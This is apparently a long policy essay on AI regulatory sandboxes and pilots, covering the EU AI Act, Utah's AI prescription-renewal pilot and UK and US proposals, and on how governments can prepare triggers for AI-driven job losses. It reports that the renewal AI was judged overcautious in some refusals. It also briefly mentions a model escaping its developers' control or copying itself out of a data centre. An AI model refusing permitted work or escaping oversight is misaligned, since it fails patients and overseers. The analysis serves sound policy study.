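Article 57 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running, originally by 2 August 2026. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026) cites figures from the European Parliament's researchers showing that only Spain had one open a year before that deadline. Five other countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and sixteen had communicated no plans. Spain's sandbox has hosted twelve high-risk systems, the category with the strictest duties under the Act.

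In June 2026 the EU's member governments gave final approval to a package of changes that moved the deadline for setting up sandboxes to 2 August 2027. According to *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, a guide by the law firm Cooley, the sandboxes and the rules for high-risk AI in areas such as hiring and education were originally due on the same day. A firm in a country that only just met the deadline would have had no time to practise. One advantage of the delay is that such a firm will now have four months, because those rules start on 2 December 2027.

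The European scheme is closer to advice than to a waiver. Under Article 57 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a firm agrees a testing plan with the national authority, receives guidance, and leaves with an exit report it can use as evidence of compliance. The firm remains liable for any damage to other people, but if it follows the plan and the guidance in good faith, the authority cannot fine it for breaking the Act.

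Regulators should learn a lot about where firms find the Act confusing, but they will learn less about whether its rules protect anyone, because Article 57 does not require them to compare firms in the sandbox with firms outside it. National authorities must publish annual reports or summaries of them, but the exit report on a particular product becomes public only if both the firm and the authority agree. The EU has already relaxed its timetable for high-risk AI, but sandbox results are very unlikely to have been the reason, because so few sandboxes are open.

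### Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions

Utah has gone much further. In October 2025 its AI office signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI answers medical questions, to let the AI renew prescriptions for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The state announced the pilot in January 2026.

The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The AI checks a prescription database for more recent changes, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent laboratory tests. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 medicines. The AI may not handle controlled substances, start a new medicine or change a dose.

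Normally only a licensed professional can authorise a renewal. The state's licensing division agreed not to enforce that rule against Doctronic's AI, provided the company withdrew human review in stages:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000, a doctor checks each renewal afterwards.
- After that, doctors check a monthly sample of 5% to 10%.

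This order is sensible because the company has to show that doctors agree with the AI before patients depend on it. But the agreement only required Doctronic to report measures such as how often doctors agreed with the AI, and set no targets for them.

### What the first results show

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covers the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved in 97% of cases. The AI declined to renew in the other 28%, and doctors thought it had been too cautious in about three in ten of those.

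Out of every 1,000 requests, then, the AI recommended 720 renewals. The first doctor hesitated over

0.09 × 720 ≈ 65

of them, and neither doctor approved about 22. If the AI performed the same way in the second stage, those 22 patients would get their medicine before any doctor saw the case. Some of them would come to no harm, since the doctors often only wanted more information.

The method probably makes the AI look better than it is. The doctors worked with Doctronic, and they reviewed the AI's recommendation instead of making their own decision first, which may have made them more likely to agree. Asking a second doctor only when the first has doubts can raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

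The state's definition of agreement matters a lot because later Utah pilots have numerical thresholds. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* gives the thresholds for Legion Health's pilot, which started after Doctronic's. The office has since published the standard for Nolla Health, whose AI will diagnose acne and prescribe creams for it.

| Company | Review in the first stage | Agreement needed to move on |
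|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | One doctor | No figure in the original agreement |
| Legion Health | One clinician, for 250 requests | More than 98%, then 99% over the next 1,000 |
| Nolla Health | Two independent doctors, over hundreds of cases | At least 95%, with no missed safety stops |

Doctronic's 91% would fail both of the other companies' tests, while its 97% would pass Nolla's but fail Legion's. A threshold is only useful if the office also decides in advance who judges the AI and how they count a disagreement.

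The office has offered a different standard in *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, which report that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. This is a fairer comparison than perfect agreement, which human doctors would not reach either, but it still measures opinions about a renewal rather than what happened to the patient.

Small samples are also poor at finding rare mistakes. Suppose the AI makes a dangerous error in one renewal in 1,000. The chance of seeing no such error among the first 250 patients is

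0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 78%

and even after 1,250 patients it is about 29%. The office has since raised the bar. Doctronic must now complete 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines, instead of 250 in total, before that group can move to the second stage. The office has also removed two drugs from the list.

About three months after the launch, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but said the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages. Even then, it will be hard to tell whether patients who used the AI were more likely to keep taking their medicine, because there is no control group.

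### The doctors object

In April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They said they had learned of it only after the system went live, and argued that renewing a prescription is a medical decision because a doctor may need to adjust the dose or notice a new side effect. They warned that without this check, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

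The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) points out that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch.

The state was right that patients faced little extra risk at that stage. But the board's main worry was about slow harm, and a doctor's agreement with the AI on the day of the renewal doesn't show that the patient will still be on the right drug a year later. The state would have to follow patients for longer and compare them with people whose own doctors had renewed their prescriptions. Those doctors may not set a high standard, since Doctronic's proposal claims that clinicians often renew without speaking to the patient. When the office considered whether to require access to patients' health records,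 its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighed the benefits of access against the information that prescribers across the country ordinarily have. Ordinary practice is the right comparison, and the pilot would be far more informative if the office measured it.

The dispute did improve the pilot. The state set up the working group with the board, started an independent evaluation, and tightened the requirements on health records.

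### Who pays if the AI is wrong

An injured patient can still sue Doctronic under the agreement, and the company promises to cover any claims against the state offices that signed it. The office requires companies to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure themselves, and forbids them to disclaim liability broadly in their terms of use.

It is less clear whether a patient would win. Michelle Mello, a health law professor, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not yet worked out whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. Mello sits on the advisory group for Utah's health pilots.

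The office assures the public that a licensed doctor's name is on every prescription and that licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched". In the Doctronic agreement, however, the licensing division promises not to enforce several rules on professional conduct against a doctor whose only role in a renewal is to be the named prescriber. A patient could still sue that doctor, but the division has given up one of its usual ways of making the doctor careful.

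### More pilots, but no new prescribing law

Utah publishes more than most governments would. Anyone can read the signed agreements, summaries of Doctronic's data and the office's annual report to the legislature. Within 30 days of the end of its agreement, Doctronic has to submit a final report covering harms, complaints and lawsuits. Most of the evidence so far comes from the company, which is a weakness, although the office says it verifies the key figures.

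The office lists five recent laws that it supported, and none deals with AI prescribing. One, from 2025, protects users of mental health chatbots. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat* records that the office signed an agreement in December 2024 with ElizaChat, which makes a wellness app for teenagers. The legislature passed the chatbot law within months, so it may have learned from the drafting of the agreement but can have seen few results.

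The programme has grown faster than the evidence about it. In October 2026 Utah approved three more health pilots: another refill service, AI care plans for pelvic floor therapy, and Nolla's acne treatment, the first pilot in which an AI starts a prescription instead of renewing one. Vaidya (2026) notes in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that these pilots could eventually run without human review. But they have stronger safeguards, including outside evaluators, than Doctronic's pilot had at the start.

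### Plans in London and Washington

Britain's government wants a sandbox that covers the whole economy. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Growth Lab* (2025) asked for views on letting firms use AI products "that current regulation hinders", under targeted changes to the rules and careful monitoring. Ministers would need a new Act of Parliament to make those changes. A minister told the House of Lords that the government intended to introduce one, according to Westminster Brief's *AI Growth Lab*.

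For now, Britain has an advisory sandbox. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a technology consultancy, reports that an advisory lab opened on 9 June 2026 with a pilot in legal services, and that the government aimed to bring in legislation for the full version late in the year. Until Parliament passes the legislation, the lab can help firms understand the rules but cannot test what happens without them.

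Unlike Utah's scheme, the proposed lab would give ministers a way to make a successful change permanent. The law firm Wiggin explains that they could use secondary legislation, which Parliament usually passes quickly and cannot normally amend. That would help with the problem the American cities had, where good results led to nothing because nobody was responsible for acting on them. But it would also make it easier for ministers to keep a change on weak evidence. The government has promised "evidence-led regulatory reform", in a minister's answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but this means little until the government specifies what it will compare the results with.

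In the United States, Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, which still described it as a proposal in early 2026. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Texas, Arizona and Delaware have their own sandbox schemes.

### Deregulation by another name?

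Critics suspect that sandboxes let governments remove rules without having to argue for removing them. A legislature might refuse to let AI prescribe medicine, but a sandbox office can exempt one company, then four, then extend the exemptions. By the time anyone evaluates the results, patients and companies depend on the service and nobody wants to stop it. Mello has seen something like this in health care, where people approve one use of AI and soon have far more than they planned. By the time Utah's office presented to the medical board, it had about 40 more proposals to consider.

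The office replies that most of Utah's rules are older than the technology, so a rule can keep a good product off the market without protecting anyone. The office waives only the named rule, and every other law still applies. It also says it is less willing to test products whose possible harms are more severe or harder to undo.

Its record gives this reply some support. A government set on deregulation would not have lengthened Doctronic's first stage or backed laws against deepfakes and for AI disclosure. Stronger evidence would be a pilot that the office ended because of bad results, followed by a public decision to keep the rule. A ten-year federal waiver is much harder to defend as an experiment. Few AI products last nearly that long, and Utah's three-year limit is enough for most questions a pilot could answer.

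Critics also complain that sandboxes favour the firms they admit. Utah's agreements exempt one named company, so a rival with an equally good product has to obey the rule until it gets its own agreement. The British funding results suggest that this advantage is worth money. Utah forbids companies to mention their agreement in advertising without permission and says that taking part is not an endorsement. These limits help a little, but companies still get publicity when the press interviews their founders about the pilot.

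If more firms qualify for a sandbox than a regulator can supervise, a lottery would be a fairer way to choose among them, like the one Ireland uses to select artists for its basic income scheme. The firms not selected would also form a control group for measuring the effect of admission.

### Turning a sandbox into an evaluated pilot

A sandbox becomes a full pilot when a government can use its results to decide whether to change a rule. Utah, for example, might test whether patients do at least as well when an AI renews their prescriptions without a doctor approving each one.

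To answer it, the office could invite patients who want to use the service and draw lots. Half would use the AI, and the other half would renew in the usual way for a year. Pharmacy records would show how many in each group ran out of medicine, and hospital records would show how many became seriously ill. If the usual process leaves 20% of patients with a gap in their medicine and the AI reduces this to 15%, a trial with 80% power needs about 900 people in each group. Harm is harder to detect. If 1% of patients would normally go into hospital because of a problem with their medicine, the trial would need

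(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300 people

in each group to detect a doubling of that risk. A trial that was just large enough to show the benefit could easily miss the harm.

Independent doctors could meanwhile judge a mix of decisions by the AI and other doctors, without knowing who made each one. This would remove the temptation to go along with the AI and show how often ordinary prescribers make the same mistakes.

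The office would also need to limit changes to the AI. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where doctors found it too cautious. The tuned version may well be better, but the doctors did not check it. A sensible agreement would let the company fix dangerous faults at once and require it to repeat the first stage after any change that makes approval more likely.

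One company's success would not justify a new law either. Doctronic volunteered, negotiated its own safeguards and knows the state and the press are watching, much as ambitious county leaders in China knew Beijing was watching their trials. If the legislature dropped the rule for everyone, less careful companies would enter and the office could not examine each one so closely. Before changing the law, Utah could test several companies under identical terms, supervising each only as closely as it could supervise every company in the market.

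The legislature and the office could agree at the start which results would lead them to change the rule, keep it or stop the pilot early. They could also pay an outside team to publish the findings, whatever they were. Utah's three-year limit is long enough for this. The office could spend the first year enrolling about 4,600 patients and the second following them, leaving the legislature a year to decide before the exemption ran out.

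## When AI moves faster than a pilot, or a failure cannot be undone

Pilots are slow. The French job-placement trial took five years, and OpenResearch's main results came out more than eight years after Sam Altman suggested a trial. Whether governments can wait that long depends on how fast AI changes what they are trying to govern, and well-informed people's estimates of that differ by decades.

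### Decades or a few years

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the AI transition to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products that use them, and the slow process of people changing how they work. Methods can improve suddenly, but companies still have to find out what AI does well and reorganise around it. Factories took nearly 40 years to benefit much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around the production line. Developers spent more than two decades on self-driving cars, because they could not safely let the cars learn from mistakes on public roads.

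Narayanan and Kapoor expect the most dangerous uses to spread most slowly, partly because regulators require it. One tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a clue that comes too late to be useful.

Some of their figures are now old, such as those from an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, though for no more than 3.5% of all working hours. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. But they still hold their main view, that the speed at which people and organisations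 change will determine the pace of the AI transition.

The AI Futures Project expects superintelligence in 2030 unless governments intervene. Watney reports that researchers at AI companies see a realistic chance of recursive self-improvement beginning within one or two years. Recent measurements do not settle how soon either will happen. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR, which measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, made as much progress in one year as it would previously have made in two. METR attributed 80% of the speed-up to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave leading models thousands of dollars' worth of computing time to invent a new way of training AI. The best attempts achieved 15% of the gains from a recent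 technique developed by human researchers. These findings are compatible because AI can speed up researchers considerably before it can replace them.

Forecasts about jobs are just as far apart. Tawil's *The AI Labor Debate* (2026) sorts them into three camps: the "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large part of office work within about a decade, the "patient" expect gradual change over several decades, and the "excited" expect AI to create more jobs than it removes. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) list six recent sets of predictions, including a forecasting study by Ezra Karger and many co-authors, and conclude that "immense uncertainty remains". They decline to assign probabilities to their own scenarios.

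Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is convincing for job losses, because a law firm is unlikely to dismiss its staff before it trusts AI with their work. It is weaker for dangers that arise inside AI companies, because a model that escapes its developers' control can do harm before anyone has adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor think risks come mainly from using AI rather than developing it, but AI companies already use their models to build the next ones. Pilots are therefore much better suited to unemployment benefits, which a government may have ten or twenty years to improve, than to rules for automated AI research, which it may have only a year or two to settle.

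AI may make pilots quicker to design and analyse, but it can't do much to shorten the wait for outcomes such as how many people have work after twelve months.

### When a pilot is worth the wait

The value of a pilot depends on the time available, as an example with invented numbers shows. A government is considering a policy with a 50% chance of working. The policy would bring benefits worth 10 a year if it works and cost 6 a year if it fails. A cheap pilot would show for certain whether the policy works, but would take three years.

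If the government adopts the policy straight away and for good, the average result over 20 years is

20 × (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6) = 40

If it runs the pilot first, it gets nothing for three years and then adopts the policy only if it works:

17 × 0.5 × 10 = 85

The difference of 45 is the pilot's option value, which is what it is worth to keep the choice open until more is known.

Now suppose that after five years AI will have changed the economy so much that the policy no longer matters. Adopting it without a pilot yields 5 × 2 = 10. Piloting first leaves only two useful years and yields 2 × 5 = 10, so the government gains nothing by testing. If the policy would matter for less than five years, the government would do better to adopt it untested. This is part of the case for slowing AI down, as Plan A would.

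The government could also adopt the policy at once and withdraw it after three years if it fails. Over 20 years this yields

0.5 × 10 × 20 − 0.5 × 6 × 3 = 91

which beats the pilot, because a policy that works starts three years sooner. But if failure costs 15 a year instead of 6, the result falls to 77.5, and the pilot is better again.

| Strategy | 20 years, failure costs 6 a year | 5 years, failure costs 6 a year | 20 years, failure costs 15 a year |
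|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for good | 40 | 10 | −50 |
| Pilot for 3 years, then adopt if it works | 85 | 10 | 85 |
| Adopt now, withdraw after 3 years if it fails | 91 | 16 | 77.5 |

With these odds, adopting at once and withdrawing failures is the best choice whenever a failed policy loses less than 10 a year. That assumes the government can withdraw. If it might instead be stuck with a failed policy for the full 20 years, losing 6 a year, adopting at once beats the pilot only if its chance of withdrawing on time is at least 88%. Few governments could be that confident. Kenya, for example, made its 18,000 contract teachers permanent within a year.

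The government also has to find out that the policy is failing, which is harder once it applies to everyone, as with Finland's activation model. If the government wants to act quickly and still learn, it can phase the policy in in random order, as Mexico did with Progresa.

Real pilots are sometimes wrong, too. If the pilot in the illustration were right only 80% of the time, piloting first would yield about 58 over 20 years. That is still better than adopting the policy permanently, but much worse than adopting one the government can easily withdraw.

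### Harm that nobody can correct

Learning from failure requires that someone still has the power to try something else. Donald Campbell's official could replace Policy A with Policy B after five bad years because the country still existed and the official still had authority. Some feared outcomes of AI would leave no such chance. Rodriguez and Cox recount that *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

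A good safety record is also poor evidence about rare disasters. Suppose nobody knows whether the risk of an irreversible disaster is 1% a year or 0.1% a year. The chance of ten safe years is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, at the higher risk and 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%, at the lower one. Ten safe years would therefore do little to show which risk was the real one, even though the chance of disaster over a century would be about 63% at the higher risk and about 10% at the lower.

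Keeping a pilot small limits the damage only if the damage depends on the pilot's size. A cash scheme for 2,000 households that goes wrong harms those households, but an AI system that copies itself out of a data centre during a pilot may do as much damage as one that does so during a full rollout.

Some scholars conclude that governments should forbid a technology that might cause extinction, because even a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, accept the theory but not the conclusion. They point out that research would continue in authoritarian states, and that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. They are right that the argument does not show which policy is safest, because if every option carries some risk of an infinite loss, a government has to compare how likely each loss is.

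Winter and Bullock then fall back on the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. This is weak evidence about the risk of extinction, because nobody would have survived to record a technology that killed everyone.

Waiting can also do permanent harm. Dynan and colleagues worry that nearly all the gains from AI could go to people who own capital. Those owners would also gain political influence, and by the time this was clear from the statistics, they might be able to block any attempt to share the gains. A government that waited for the results of a five-year trial of public shareholdings could lose the power to introduce them.

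### What governments can rehearse

People can learn about some disasters without living through them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, advises governments to look beyond harms that have already happened. It recommends also using historical cases, simulations and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail.

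Drills let officials fail without causing harm. A government that might one day order a company to stop training an AI model could practise giving the order and time how long the company took to comply. States could also test their benefit systems. During the pandemic, many American states' computer systems were overloaded by unemployment claims, and the states took months to introduce emergency extensions, according to Anthropic's economic policy framework (2026). A state could send a million fictitious claims through a copy of its system to see how long the payments would take, and learn within weeks whether it could handle mass layoffs caused by AI.

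Governments can also try audits now. Winter and Bullock want independent auditors to check whether an AI company's safety plan is good enough and whether the company follows it. A regulator could test the auditors by having researchers plant faults in a few models and counting how many each firm finds. This would expose careless firms, but it wouldn't show whether auditors can find faults that nobody yet knows how to plant.

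Reporting rules place very little burden on companies. Winter and Bullock estimate that a federal rule proposed during the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months. The Trump administration took office before the rule was final, and the government abandoned it. Five companies are far too few for a randomised trial, so officials would have to judge such a rule by whether they learned anything from the reports in time to use it. Reports of accidents among the public could be numerous enough for statistical analysis.

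Watney suggests two institutions for learning about AI's dangers at different stages. One would investigate AI accidents and near misses, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for American transport. The other would use very large amounts of computing power to test, under carefully controlled conditions, how much harm the strongest models could do. The second is particularly useful when AI is moving fast. A misuse that requires very expensive computing today may be cheap in a year or two, and a government that had already seen it in tests would have that time to prepare.

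None of this shows how an AI much more capable than today's would behave, but drills can show whether people are ready to respond, which is worth knowing whichever forecast is right.

### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock make the fullest case for preparing without committing to a plan. They assume that AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, possibly within ten years. They also assume that nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, that governments will have to oversee a technology with major military uses, and that building offices able to do this well takes years. They conclude that governments should avoid strict rules for now and prepare to write good ones later.

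This means collecting information from AI companies, protecting employees who report dangers, testing models, guarding them against theft and hiring experts. The proposal is "radical" mainly because Winter and Bullock would have governments spend almost without limit on these preparations. They reason that even a measure with only a 5% chance of improving the transition would justify its cost many times over.

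That argument is too broad, because it would justify nearly any project with a small chance of helping. Expertise is also limited, as well as money. Winter and Bullock themselves explain that governments struggle to hire the people they need because AI companies can pay many times as much. Useless projects would take up the time of experts who are needed on good ones.

Winter and Bullock's advice on how to write rules is more persuasive. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and the final training run of its base model had cost less than $6 million. If SB 1047 had become law, only another bill could have lowered the $100 million threshold. Winter and Bullock would let a regulator define which models a law covers,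 so that the definition can keep up with the technology. They admit that this gives unelected officials more power.

Winter and Bullock apply the same reasoning to laws that would stop other governments from acting. In 2025 the US Congress considered barring states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, before the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock opposed the measure because Congress would have been unlikely to reverse it or to pass a national law in its place.

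*Radical Optionality* is weakest on what happens when preparation is over. Winter and Bullock recommend "if-then" rules, which take effect when a stated condition occurs, but do not propose a particular condition. They also decline to recommend wider emergency powers, because a government could use them to entrench itself or punish opponents. This is a reasonable fear, and Séb Krier shares it. But Winter and Bullock accept that the classic AI catastrophes would call for quick and decisive action. A government that followed their advice might see a disaster coming and still lack the authority to stop it.

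Their plan also needs time. If AI companies automate their own research within two years, an agency founded today would barely have finished hiring by then.

### Policies that suit several futures

Dynan and colleagues ask which economic policies would be useful in more than one future. They examine four scenarios for the United States over the next 30 years and compare each with official budget projections.

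| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 percentage points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income |
| Inequality grows | 0.5 percentage points | None | The richest fifth |
| Old jobs go and new ones appear | 0.5 percentage points | 2% | The richest fifth |
| Many jobs go for good | 1 percentage point | 6% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth |

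Waiting until one of these futures arrives would let the government fit its policy to the actual problem, but collecting data and reaching political agreement take time. When Chinese imports put many Americans out of work, much of the policy debate began only after the damage had become entrenched.

The alternative is to start small with policies that would help in several scenarios. Dynan and colleagues suggest a limited, modernised version of the old trade programme for displaced workers, and modest government purchases of company shares. If AI is very disruptive, the government can expand an existing programme. If not, better help for displaced workers would still be useful, because trade and older technologies will go on destroying jobs.

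Other policies make sense in only one of these futures. If jobs became permanently scarce, the government might lower the retirement age so that older workers made room for younger ones. In any other scenario this would be an expensive mistake, since the United States has spent decades encouraging people to retire later. It would be better to prepare such a policy but enact it only if it is needed.

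Dynan and colleagues say the costs of acting early "might not be large", but they do not estimate them. Their four scenarios also leave out much faster growth. Even the most disruptive adds only 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth, whereas the economy in *AI 2040* grows by about 50% in a single year. A small programme for displaced workers may work well in all four scenarios and still be far from adequate in an economy growing that fast.

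Tawil reaches a similar conclusion from the dispute over jobs. He recommends better data and pilots of wage insurance and practical training, because these would help whichever camp is right. A wage insurance trial that began in 2027 could produce results before the patient camp expects serious disruption. If the alarmed camp is right, the government would at least have an office able to make the payments.

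### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic does not try to predict how many jobs AI will destroy. Its framework for the United States ties stronger measures to higher unemployment.

| Tier | Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5%, with many people changing jobs | Investment accounts for every American, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for companies that retrain staff |
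| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically, payments for people whose benefits have run out, rules to slow job losses |
| 3 | Above any historical peak | Long-term income support, and perhaps a basic income, public investment funds and new taxes on capital or AI |

Anthropic calls the policies in the lower tiers the most promising on current evidence, and says it is not ready to recommend specific policies for a new tax system or a basic income. It has also promised $200 million for trials and evaluations, according to its *Policy on the AI Exponential*. On the same page, it concedes that AI may advance so fast that some proposals become inadequate before anyone can carry them out.

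The investment accounts illustrate this risk. They have to start before job losses become visible, because savings take time to grow. At an assumed return of 7% a year, $1,000 becomes about $3,900 in 20 years but only $1,400 in five. The accounts would help much less if AI put many people out of work soon than if it changed the economy slowly. Anthropic acknowledges this and would combine the accounts with income support.

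A policy that suits one tier may also do harm in another. Anthropic warns that some early measures could worsen a permanent job shortage by tying income more closely to employment. Wage insurance may be one of these measures, because it pays only people who have found work. Yet Anthropic would make it more generous in the third tier, when work would be hardest to find.

The rules to slow job losses probably come too late, because by the time unemployment reached 10%, many companies would have reorganised around AI and few would rehire the people they had dismissed. AI companies have an interest in delaying limits and taxes on their products, though Anthropic says it is willing to pay its fair share.

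### Is unemployment a late signal?

Anthropic chose unemployment as its main trigger because people understand it and governments measure it regularly. Voters can therefore see for themselves whether the rate has passed 10%. But the rate leaves out anyone who has stopped looking for a job.

Suppose 95 of the 100 people in a town's workforce have jobs and five are unemployed. AI then eliminates six jobs. If all six people look for new ones, unemployment rises to 11%, which would put the town in Anthropic's second tier. If four of them give up looking, unemployment rises to only 7.3% (7 out of 96), although the town has lost the same number of jobs.

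Something similar happens in Dynan and colleagues' most disruptive scenario. Unemployment rises by only 2 percentage points, because twice as many people leave the workforce as become unemployed. If the rate started at 5%, it would reach 7%. The United States could therefore lose 6% of its workers permanently, with all the extra income going to owners of capital, and never reach Anthropic's second tier.

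A national average can also hide harm to one group. Tawil cites a Stanford study from November 2025 which found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers. Economists dispute how much of this AI caused, but the fall would not have set off a trigger based on national unemployment. Anthropic advises governments to watch wages, workforce participation and labour's share of national income, but it sets no thresholds for them.

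An earlier signal would give more false alarms. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a large AI job shock has a 5% chance of starting in any year. An early signal catches 90% of such shocks but also goes off in 20% of ordinary years. The chance that an alarm is real is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 19%

so about four alarms in five would be false. That might be acceptable for a policy that is cheap and easy to withdraw, such as a few extra weeks of unemployment benefits. It would be a poor basis for restricting AI across the whole economy.

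Even an accurate unemployment figure can't show why people are out of work. Anthropic distinguishes a temporary shock, which calls for temporary help, from a lasting fall in the demand for labour, which calls for permanent changes. Unemployment could reach 10% in either case. A government could safely make longer benefits automatic because they would be sensible in both cases, but it would need to know which it was facing before it adopted a new tax system.

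Unemployment is the wrong signal for the most dangerous kinds of AI, because a model could help someone build a biological weapon while unemployment was still low.

### Who decides

Vitalik Buterin proposed that both sides of the AI debate agree on triggers in advance, and Zvi asked who would honour the agreement. One answer is to write the triggers into law. Dynan and colleagues suggest that Congress could pass a law that would start help for displaced workers if unemployment stayed above a set level, and start share purchases if capital's portion of national income rose above a set level.

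A later Congress could still repeal such a law, but opponents would have to win a vote to stop the policy instead of just blocking one to start it. That matters because Congress is slow to legislate; Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills became law in 2023. Because repeal would be as hard as passing a law, the law should also specify when the policy ends.

Triggers based on what AI can do raise the harder problem of who measures it. Tawil reports that in March 2026, expert judges rated a leading model's work at least as good as a professional's on 83% of the office tasks in one test. In the same month, the best model on a test of longer freelance projects met the human standard on about 4% of them. If a law had been written to take effect once AI matched people on half of all tasks, whoever chose the test would have decided whether it applied. Companies have since released stronger models,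 but this problem remains.

The companies also hold much of the evidence. Anthropic commissioned METR's estimate of how much AI had sped up its research, then withheld from the public version the evidence METR considered most useful, in case it helped competitors. This may be a good reason for secrecy, but a government could not base a trigger on figures that the affected company can withhold. It would need legal access to the data and its own staff to check them, the sort of preparation Winter and Bullock recommend.

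Bommasani and colleagues advise governments to plan for changing their thresholds and, if necessary, the measures they are based on. A fixed trigger may become useless as AI changes, but one that officials can adjust freely may never go off, because they can raise the threshold whenever it becomes inconvenient. A workable compromise would let an independent agency revise the measure on a published schedule, but require a legislative vote to suspend a trigger that has already gone off.

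A government can test a trigger on past data before relying on it. Using statistics from recessions and from towns that lost factories to Chinese competition, officials could check whether the trigger would have gone off, how many months after the first layoffs, and how often it would have given a false alarm. An AI shock might look different from these, but the test would take only weeks and would rule out triggers that are plainly too slow.
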